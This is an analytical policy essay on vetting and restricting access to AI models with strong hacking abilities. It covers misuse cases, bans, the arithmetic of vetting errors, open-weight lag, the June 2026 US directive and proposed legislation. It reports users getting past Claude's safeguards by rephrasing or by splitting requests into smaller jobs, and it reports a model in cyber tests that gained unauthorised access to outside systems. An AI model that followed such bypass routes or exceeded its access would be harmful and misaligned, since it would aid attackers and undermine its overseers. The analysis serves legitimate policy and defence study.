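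The third set of cases involved surveillance by governments and their contractors, who used ordinary Claude models. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service built a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Two units linked to Iranian security agencies built tools to identify social media users, and one of their organisations claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. In China, an office that monitors religious groups used Claude to do work that had once needed several teams of analysts.

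Claude's safeguards were inconsistent in these cases. Claude refused to produce a report for a user connected with Chinese policing, but after the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who then had more success by splitting the work into smaller jobs.

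Anthropic has published few dates from which anyone could calculate a delay:

| Operation | Known duration | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Start not stated | Over the ten days after detection in mid-September |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | 130 days for one component, reportedly | Date not stated |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | A month, on stolen API keys | Date not stated |
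| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About three weeks on one stolen key | Date not stated |
| Commercial profiling of users in Iran and the Gulf | Start not stated | June 2026, at the pilot stage |
| Mali's surveillance platform | Start not stated | Date not stated, and the platform went into use anyway |

One other case may give a minimum for how long a user kept access after misusing a model. A former editor of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write political articles. The editor also spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted from December onwards, so if Claude helped with those claims, the editor kept access for at least two months after the vote.

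These delays are not obviously shorter than those in the spyware cases, where the fastest vendor took about two months. But Anthropic relied much less on outsiders to report misuse. Its September report describes nine influence operations, in which people secretly tried to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic found seven through its own monitoring and investigations, and the other two after tips from OpenAI and from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group. At NSO, outsiders prompted all but one of the 12 inquiries in 2020.

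That is evidence that hosting helps, although it comes only from operations that Anthropic chose to publish. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, said the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed them.

### Why stored requests can still hide misuse

A developer with a complete log still has to find the records that matter. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

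Anthropic had given the search to an AI agent, which missed a set of records. Staff noticed these records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Finding it took about seven months, even though these were Anthropic's own tests and no customer was trying to conceal anything.

Dangerous users don't always stand out either. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the accounts' behaviour with a public catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The median account used 16 techniques. The Chinese espionage group from 2025 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It was unusual because its software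 connected the techniques into an attack that ran largely by itself.

An auditor therefore has to follow a sequence of requests, possibly across several accounts, and not just count suspicious ones. The best single warning sign was lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

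Among ordinary accounts, moving between computers is the behaviour that best separates dangerous users from the rest, but it is much less useful for auditing approved customers. Penetration testers routinely do this with a client's permission, because the client wants to know how far an intruder could get.

Stolen keys cause a different problem, because a developer that bans the account behind a stolen key cuts off the victim as well as the thief. The French-speaking hacktivist searched public software packages for exposed API keys and wrote a program that rotated among them. Anthropic avoids some of this risk in its developer console by requiring customers in its two higher tiers to turn off API keys.

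### What a ban can't take back

A ban is most effective when the model itself is carrying out the attack. The Chinese group used Claude for most of the work in 2025, so closing its accounts removed most of its capacity. The group could have connected its software to another company's model, but it would have had to make that switch and get past new safeguards.

But the ban didn't remove the group from networks it had already entered. In Anthropic's example of one attack, Claude creates a hidden user account through which the attackers could return. The company also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access. The hacktivist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring the system would infect it again.

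A ban achieves least when a customer has used the model to build something that runs without it. Mali's platform ran on the government's own premises with local AI models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but did not affect the surveillance. A group developing guided weapons in northern Yemen had built simulation software that no longer needed Claude.

Exploits also remain usable after the developer revokes access to the model. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, set up a system in which Claude searched the software of network equipment for flaws and tested attacks on copies of the products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators added the successful exploits to a private collection, which they presumably still had after Anthropic banned them.

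A developer that has kept the log can tell the equipment's manufacturer about the flaw, and the exploit stops working once customers install the fix. Spyware vendors had no incentive to report flaws because their own products needed them. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but its account of this case doesn't mention whether the manufacturers received details of the flaws. Under zero data retention, Anthropic might not have the details to share.

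No equivalent repair exists for answers that a competitor has already used for distillation.

Banned users can also return through new accounts. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and one Iranian malware developer used free accounts in 16 organisations. Returning is harder for someone removed from a vetted programme, who would need a different identity document or a new company. Identity checks may therefore be more useful for keeping banned customers out than for deciding whom to admit, unless a banned customer pays someone else to complete them.

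Others don't return. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some users had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. A banned user who switches loses only the hosted model's advantage over the best free one, which matters a great deal for writing new exploits and probably very little for summarising social media posts.

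### Keeping the dangerous skill out of the ordinary model

Most of the controls described so far leave the dangerous skill in the model and restrict who can use it. In OpenAI's example, the same model refused to write an exploit for an ordinary user but wrote one for an approved user. A persuasive lie or a stolen login may therefore be enough to get the exploit.

In principle, a developer could instead train the model so that most of what it learns about attacking computers is stored in one removable part. Approved customers would use the complete model, and everyone else would use it without that part. This would be a technical form of differential access, which means giving trusted users capabilities that others don't get.

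In 2026, researchers tested one approach to such separation, called GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That hundredfold range should give some indication of how the method behaves as models grow. But a good laptop can run even the largest of these models, and the models that developers restrict are presumably far larger.

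Hacking may also be especially hard to separate from ordinary programming. A programmer repairing a flaw has to understand how the program fails, which is much of what an attacker needs to know. If the developer removes too little, the ordinary model can work out the missing parts from what it still knows about programming. Removing too much makes the model worse at writing secure software, which most hurts defenders without approval.

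If separation did work in a large model, it would fill several gaps that account controls leave. The attackers who posed as security testers could not have obtained an exploit from the model, whatever they persuaded it to believe. A stolen key to an ordinary account would be less useful, and zero data retention for ordinary customers would be less risky. A competitor that copied the ordinary model's answers would find it harder to acquire the missing skill. Hosting would help preserve the separation, because customers without the model's files can't retrain it unless the developer offers that as a service.

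Approved customers would still have the complete model, so the fourteen-person firm could attack the rival bidder as before. Separation would also do little about government surveillance. The consultant in Mali mostly needed help designing and writing software, and the Chinese office that monitored religious groups needed translation and summaries. A developer that removed those skills from its ordinary model would have little left to sell.

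## How accurate would vetting have to be?

A ban can't recover an exploit that a customer has already saved, so it matters how many harmful customers get in. That depends on how common they are among applicants and how accurate the check is. Neither NSO Group's reports nor the AI developers' programme pages give the error rates needed to work this out, so the calculations below use invented numbers.

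### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people and organisations apply for a restricted model, and 1% of them, or 100, mean harm. The developer's check stops 90% of the harmful applicants and refuses 5% of the honest ones.

The developer accepts ten harmful applicants and refuses 495 honest ones. Of its 585 refusals, only 90, or about 15%, are correct. Honest applicants outnumber harmful ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. If only 0.1% of applicants meant harm, fewer than 2% of refusals would be correct.

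The check would have cut the harmful share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 approved customers. Most of the refused applicants would still be honest, so a manager who read their applications might wrongly conclude that the check was useless.

If everyone could try three times and each result were independent, all but one or two of the honest applicants would pass, but so would 27 of the harmful ones. In practice the results aren't independent, because an honest applicant whose work email lacks a required setting will fail for the same reason every time, while a fraudster can replace the document that failed. Unlimited attempts may therefore help fraudsters more than honest applicants, which is a reasonable argument for the limit on attempts that frustrated one of OpenAI's applicants.

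### Which mistake costs more?

A developer can usually stop more harmful applicants by refusing more people. Suppose it could choose between the check above and a stricter version:

| | Basic check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants stopped | 90% | 95% |
| Honest applicants refused | 5% | 15% |
| Harmful applicants who get in | 10 | 5 |
| Honest applicants refused, in number | 495 | 1,485 |
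| Share of refusals that are correct | 15% | 6% |

The stricter check stops five more harmful applicants than the basic check but turns away 990 more honest ones, or 198 for each additional harmful applicant stopped. If a wrongful refusal costs $20,000 on average, the extra strictness is worthwhile only if a harmful customer would do more than about $4 million of damage on average. The basic check turns away 5.5 honest applicants for each harmful one it stops, so it is worthwhile if the average damage is above $110,000.

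Nobody knows the average damage a harmful customer would cause, and rare disasters could account for most of it. If one harmful customer in 100 caused $1 billion of damage and the others caused $100,000 each, the average would be about $10 million. That is above the $4 million needed to justify the stricter check, even though 99 of the 100 customers would each cause far less. This supports very strict checks for Anthropic's top tier, which permits attack tests on power grids, and looser checks for a tier that mostly helps people analyse malware.

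The harm from a wrongful refusal also varies widely. Many refused researchers lose a few irritating weeks, but a refusal can also come while a defender is handling an emergency. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach when the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. It used Zhipu's open-weight model GLM 5.2 instead. This refusal came from safeguards rather than a vetting team, but vetted access exists partly to spare defenders such refusals. Hugging Face had a decent substitute, which presumably limited the harm.

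### Leaks grow with the number of customers

Honest customers can also lose control of their access, for example through a stolen key or a dishonest employee. If this happens to 0.1% of them each year, the 9,405 honest customers who pass the basic check will add about nine cases a year, nearly as many as the ten harmful applicants who pass it.

Improving the entry check brings diminishing returns. If it stopped 99% of harmful applicants instead of 90%, the first-year total would fall from about 19 cases to ten, but a perfect check would remove only one more. Halving the rate at which honest customers lose control would remove nearly five, and would do so again every year. Once the check stops 99% of harmful applicants, the developer would do better to require hardware keys than to add another question to the application form.

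The same problem appears with a small number of large customers. If each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations leaks that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 40% for 50 organisations and about 87% for 200, roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing in April and June 2026. To keep the risk at 40% with 200 organisations, each would have to cut its yearly chance of a leak to about 0.25%.

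Leaks are probably not independent, though. Organisations use the same cloud platforms, login software and contractors, so one failure could expose many of them. In an extreme case, all 200 would depend on a single login provider, and leaks would happen only if it failed. If the provider had a 1% chance of failing each year, the annual chance of any leak would be 1% instead of 87%. The average would still be two leaks a year, because a failure would expose all 200 organisations.

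The 1% figure may also rise as a programme grows. Many of Glasswing's first members have excellent security teams. Later members may be easier targets, and attackers will look for the weakest organisation instead of choosing one at random. Counting customers also leaves out suppliers, such as the contractor whose credentials let a chat group use Mythos Preview.

Even with an 87% chance of a leak, the developer can limit the damage by ending leaked access to a hosted model. The damage depends on how quickly the developer notices, so one leak that lasts six months may well be worse than ten that each last a day.

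### What tests in another field have found

Companies that make DNA to order also have to choose their customers, because a few of the sequences they sell could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and AI models check such customers, using 41 profiles based on real researchers, including some at institutions on American sanctions lists.

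For each profile, the screeners checked whether the customer worked at the stated institution, whether the institution was a genuine life sciences organisation, whether the email domain belonged to it, and whether the customer or the institution was on a sanctions list. They flagged any problem they found. The best AI set-up got 90.2% of these flags right and the human screeners got 89.0%, a difference of about two flags out of 164. AI screening cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's review of the result, compared with $14.04 for a person working alone.

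This 90% differs from the 90% in the worked example. It is the share of flag decisions that were correct, counting all-clears as well as warnings, and the study didn't test the final decision to ship or refuse. Each customer also needed four correct answers. If the errors were independent, all four would be right for only about two-thirds of customers, though a reviewer might catch some of the mistakes.

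The two human screeners were coauthors with experience in this field, but they had no special training for the task. Every profile belonged to someone with a public record of work, which makes checking easier. Results would probably be worse for students, technicians and new companies.

The main profiles also contained no deliberate liars. In a small additional test, Acelas and colleagues used a made-up customer from "PathoSense Labs", whose web address differed from a real Belgian company's only in its ending. Eight of the ten AI set-ups were deceived. Most of them used accurate information about the real company to clear the fake one, although they caught most of the other warning signs. An AI developer that looks up an applicant in a company register could make the same mistake, because the entry shows that the company exists but not that the applicant works there.

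A test with real orders gave a much worse result. For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (2026), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered pieces of dangerous sequences from 38 providers, using a pseudonym and the address of a nonprofit that had an office but no laboratory. Of the 38, 36 shipped the pieces, and only one of those asked for authorisation from a third party. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the providers, the researchers ordered again from eight American firms, and all eight shipped.

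These results show how little firms check when the law doesn't require it and checking loses them sales. Several firms had spotted the sequences and shipped them anyway, and some told Edison and colleagues that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they asked for authorisation. Spyware vendors are in a similar position. The results are a poorer guide to what a determined screener could achieve, and they don't amount to a 95% false acceptance rate, because the orders were legal and the buyers were researchers working with the knowledge of law enforcement.

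Honest customers fail these checks for ordinary reasons. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) wrote screening forms that any DNA provider can use, and they describe the work in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. DNA providers told them that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-established universities. Some people share a name with somebody on a watchlist. An early draft of the form asked established institutions for a formal sign-off, until the team learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no process for giving one.

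Asking customers about their plans didn't help much either. Providers reported that many customers write only "research purposes". Even a detailed answer is hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another.

These errors affect some applicants more than others. In the worked example, the 495 honest people refused would probably include many at small or new organisations, or in countries whose records the screener can't read. Relaxing the rules for them could also help fraudsters, who can use a personal email address and claim that their institution has no approval process. Acelas and colleagues counted it as an error when a screener failed to flag a reputable researcher's personal address, which is fair if the flag leads to a further question but harsh if it leads to a refusal.

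### How long does the check have to work?

Vetting may only need to keep attackers out until they can get similar capabilities elsewhere. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, a refused applicant can use that instead.

Estimates of that delay differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, or about three months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same score earlier with private models. The delay between a restricted model and its first open equivalent could therefore be longer. As of May, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gave an overall average of four months since January.

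The gap appears to be wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, Barry found in October that the leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM 5.2, in mid-2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long attacks against simulated networks. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

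Public tests may understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests of various abilities, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions.

Six months is a reasonable working figure for hacking ability. Over that period, honest customers in the worked example would lose control of their access about five times instead of nine, but all ten harmful applicants would still have access from the first day, so the entry check matters more than it does over several years. The chance of at least one leak among 200 organisations falls from 87% to 63%.

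But a developer that keeps releasing stronger models has to repeat the exercise with each one. The same customers usually stay in the programme, so any harmful ones the developer missed will get the next model too.

The delay depends partly on how well developers control access. Zhipu collected answers from another American company's top model while preparing GLM 5.3, so stopping such distillation might keep open-weight models further behind.

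### Is a delay of six months worth having?

The case for delay is that defenders can use the time to fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models reached attackers. It puts the head start at about five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the paper's analysis of GLM 5.3. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, but 10,000 flaws is a lot even if many were minor.

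But finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM 5.3 could identify flaws in Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases. The head start is therefore worth much less if developers use it to find flaws faster than software companies can deliver the fixes.

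Some critics think the delay is too short to matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, says governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. Uren takes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean the same. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers gained free hacking agents nearly as good as the best closed ones while defenders couldn't get Mythos. Saxe overlooks the roughly 200 organisations that had access through Glasswing, but is right about most defenders.

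In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) questions how much harm the delay prevented. He argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that GLM 5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

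Later that month, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software made Lambert "nervous about" the argument, though he largely stood by it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs.

Even the quiet weeks after GLM 5.3's release are weak evidence about what an open-weight Mythos would have done in April. By the time of that release, defenders had been using Mythos for months to look for flaws in critical software. If they fixed enough of these flaws by then, an open-weight Mythos in April would have done more damage than GLM 5.3 did in September. But the fixes may have made little difference and attackers may have been slow to adopt the new model, which would also explain the quiet weeks.

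A six-month delay is probably worthwhile for the strongest models, because a few very damaging attacks could outweigh many wrongful refusals. But the case for refusing doubtful applicants weakens as open-weight models catch up. If a refused attacker could do 80% as much damage with an open-weight model, refusal would prevent only 20% of the damage. The stricter check in the worked example would then be worthwhile only if a harmful customer did about $20 million of damage on average, instead of $4 million. Meanwhile, wrongly refused defenders would face better-equipped attackers. Developers should loosen the checks on each model as open-weight equivalents appear, and keep the strictest checks for capabilities that no open-weight model yet has.

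## Who checks the seller's decisions?

An AI developer can loosen its checks without anyone else's permission unless a government steps in. Most big spyware vendors had less freedom because they needed a licence to export. NSO Group needed one from Israel's defence ministry for each foreign sale of Pegasus, so the ministry had approved the sales to Poland and Saudi Arabia.

### Export licences for spyware

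Under a 2007 Israeli law, a company needs one licence from the defence ministry to market a defence product to a foreign buyer and another to deliver it, so the ministry can stop a sale at two points. The ministry can presumably also ask Israel's intelligence services about the buyer, which should give it better evidence of how the buyer intends to use the product than a vendor would get from a questionnaire.

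In December 2021 the ministry tightened the end-user declaration, which a foreign government signs before it buys a system. The buyer promises to use the system only against terrorism and serious crime, and the definitions exclude mere criticism of the state. If the buyer breaks its promise, Israel can restrict or disconnect the system. These terms are sensible, but they closely resemble those in NSO's own contract, and they still rely on the buyer to police itself.

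The ministry also belongs to a government that wants diplomatic support from the buyers. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel in United Nations votes after getting Pegasus. Israel renewed Saudi Arabia's lapsed licence when it wanted Saudi goodwill. According to The New York Times, Israel also wouldn't let Ukraine buy Pegasus or let Estonia use it against Russian phones, because it didn't want to anger Russia. A ministry that cared only about abuse would probably have been less strict with Estonia than with Saudi Arabia.

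The Wassenaar controls of 2013 gave exporting countries a common list of items to license, including systems for building, delivering and controlling intrusion software. Each member still decides which licences to grant, and no member can veto another's decision. The United States didn't bring the controls into force until 2022. Italy used its new powers to give Hacking Team a blanket export licence, then withdrew it in 2016, the year after the company's internal files leaked.

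### American sanctions and a voluntary code

The US Entity List targeted vendors rather than individual sales. After the Commerce Department listed NSO in November 2021, American companies needed a licence to export to it, and the department would normally refuse one. Within about five weeks, Israel had shortened its list of permitted countries and rewritten the end-user declaration. Israel might have acted anyway, because the Pegasus Project had already embarrassed it, but pressure from an ally seems to have achieved more than eight years of Wassenaar controls had.

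In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, along with his associate Sara Hamou and five companies. Sanctions are harsher than the Entity List because they freeze a target's American assets and stop Americans from doing business with it.

Both measures are easy to reverse. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two other people linked to Intellexa, who an official told Reuters had taken steps to distance themselves from the group. Two months later the Athens court convicted Hamou alongside Dilian. The American government is also a spyware customer. In August 2025 its immigration agency, ICE, revived a $2 million contract with Paragon that the previous administration had paused for review.

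Removing a vendor from the Commerce Department's Entity List can reward reform, and without that possibility a listed vendor would have little reason to change. In February 2024 the department listed Sandvine, a Canadian company whose network equipment Egypt had used for censorship and surveillance. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company had pulled out of dozens of countries.

The Pall Mall code of practice covers more than any of these measures, because governments that support it accept standards for their own use of hacking tools as well as for exports. But it has no inspector or penalties, and Israel was not among the states that first endorsed it in April 2025. So far, its main effect has been to give critics a written standard to cite against governments.

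### The events of June 2026

Before Executive Order 14409, American AI companies chose the customers for their restricted models themselves. President Donald Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

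On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

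The letter didn't explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

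OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies on the same day that Mythos partly returned. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company. OpenAI more mildly calls the release a limited preview at the government's request for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company had shown officials the model for about a month and hadn't expected them to review individual customers. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

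The framework didn't settle who chooses the customers. In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models (story copied in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

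Part of its content has leaked. It exempts American companies' open-weight models, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The exemption is strange on security grounds, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. It is easier to defend if such models remain much less capable than the best closed ones.

### What the shutdown cost

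The June directive unintentionally tested whether a seller could revoke every customer's access at once. Anthropic was able to do so on the day it received the letter. By contrast, spyware vendors had taken months to drop a single customer, mostly out of reluctance.

However, Anthropic could not cut off only the people the government was worried about. Its vetting wouldn't have helped much, because it approves organisations for Mythos and lets them choose which staff use it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic maintain access for Americans. But nationality is poor evidence of intended use, and Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries with power grids and hospitals to protect.

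Fable's users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to Anthropic, lost the model for almost 19 days. They could switch to older Claude models, which limited the harm. The Glasswing partners lost more, because no public model could fully replace Mythos, and even among American partners the shortest wait was two weeks.

The security benefit was probably very small. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The government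 may have had evidence that it didn't share.

The case for withdrawing Mythos was even weaker. A way around Fable's safeguards is worrying because it might give the public what approved Mythos customers already have. That was no reason to take Mythos away from those customers, unless the government distrusted them for some other reason.

The settlement also made things worse for legitimate users. Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless requests more often in ordinary coding.

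### A government seat in the top tier

The US government now helps review every application for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic's published terms don't specify which agency takes part or whether it can veto an applicant.

A good reason to involve the government at this level is that an intelligence agency may know that a testing firm with genuine certificates is a front for a foreign military. Anthropic could hardly discover that from a registration number.

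But the US government, which helps review these applicants, also runs its own hacking operations. Applicants have to show that they have permission to test particular critical systems, so a European testing firm might have to tell it which grids the firm is about to test. Some firms will reasonably refuse. Others might pass or fail the review because of a trade dispute, much as Estonia's use of Pegasus depended on Israel's relations with Russia.

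### Does gatekeeping concentrate power?

Critics from across American politics object to how much power the administration has gained. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, under secret rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside would know. The free-market James Madison Institute worries that if the government stands between a company and its revenue, it can demand concessions that have nothing to do with security, including limits on speech.

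The White House's claim that the framework is voluntary is hard to accept after the directive. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval regime in practice. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, but export controls gave it similar power over Anthropic without a new law. A company that has watched a competitor lose two products in an afternoon will probably agree to what the government asks.

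Anthropic also had reason to suspect hostility, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. But revenge can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks after the directive the government restricted OpenAI, which had no such quarrel. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, instead blamed a lack of preparation and expertise, calling the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

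The companies also have too much discretion. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone can do after a refusal. OpenAI's support staff can't explain refusals. Approval is also commercially valuable, because a bank or software company with early access can fix its products months before a smaller competitor knows what is wrong with its own. Anthropic chose the first such companies by itself.

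RUSI is particularly concerned about how other countries will react. Users in allied states learned in June that Washington could remove a model overnight, and RUSI expects some governments to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If that happens, gatekeeping will push some honest users towards models with no vetting.

These objections are compatible with restricting access to Mythos. RUSI accepts that tiered access can be reasonable, and the Center for American Progress thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. They want something closer to the European Union's AI Act, whose regulator can also demand access to models and test them, but under published powers. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

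Published rules would help a refused applicant or a company facing a directive. They would do less to reduce the concentration of power, because only a few companies, all in one country, have models this capable. Open-weight models spread that power more widely within months, but attackers get it too.

### Remedies from outside the company

An independent audit would let outsiders check a developer's account of its own decisions, which nobody could do with NSO's. An auditor could compare a sample of customer files with the stored requests, and publish how many customers the developer had approved, refused and removed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors might study only the models, not customer files.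 The main objection is that the company hires and pays the auditor, just as NSO chose the independent member of its board committee. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, but no auditor could inspect requests that the developer hadn't stored.

The Atlantic Council's proposal to make resellers disclose their real owners targets the shell companies and intermediaries that hid spyware sales. It might have exposed MiniMax's resale service. But the relays that serve users in China already break the developers' terms, and their operators won't file ownership papers. Disclosure would work better on authorised resellers, which are easier to supervise even without it.

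A legal duty to run KYC checks would stop careful sellers from losing business to careless ones. Hacking Team's voluntary policy, for example, didn't stop it from serving Sudan. There is a precedent in AI, since the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. But identity checks are the part of vetting that developers already do best, and Poland's anti-corruption bureau would have passed any KYC check.

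Developers could also hand the decisions to an outside body, such as a public agency or a nonprofit that several companies fund. This would remove the conflict of interest when the buyer pays the vetter. It could give refused applicants one place to appeal, and stop customers from applying to Anthropic the day after OpenAI bans them. But Israel's defence ministry was an outside body too, and it had its own reasons to approve bad customers. One body deciding for every company would be an even better target for political pressure than several companies are. A safer version would leave admission with the developers and let the outside body hear appeals and share information about bans.

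Liability could change developers' incentives the most. If a developer had to pay for the harm its approved customers caused, whether or not it knew about it, it would not have the incentive spyware vendors have to avoid looking at customers' logs.

A developer that had to pay for the harm its customers caused might refuse far too many people. Suppose a small testing firm brings in $5,000 of profit and the average harmful customer causes $10 million of damage. The developer would expect to lose money on any applicant with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being harmful. In the earlier worked example, about one in 940 approved customers was harmful, so the developer would expect to lose money even on an average customer who had passed the check. It would also ignore the losses of defenders it had wrongly refused, because it doesn't pay for them. A cap on damages, or a defence for developers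 that had audited properly, would reduce this problem, but a weak audit might then become a cheap way to avoid paying.

### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
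| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Government approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an independent audit, so it addresses a problem seen in the spyware industry, where companies assess themselves. But testers would have no binding federal standard to apply. The original July version would have set national rules to prevent requirements from varying by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place.

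The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system with public rules and give the government's current approach a legal basis. This would address the complaint about secret rules but not the one about concentrated power. Israel's licensing system also had a clear legal basis, but diplomacy still influenced its decisions.

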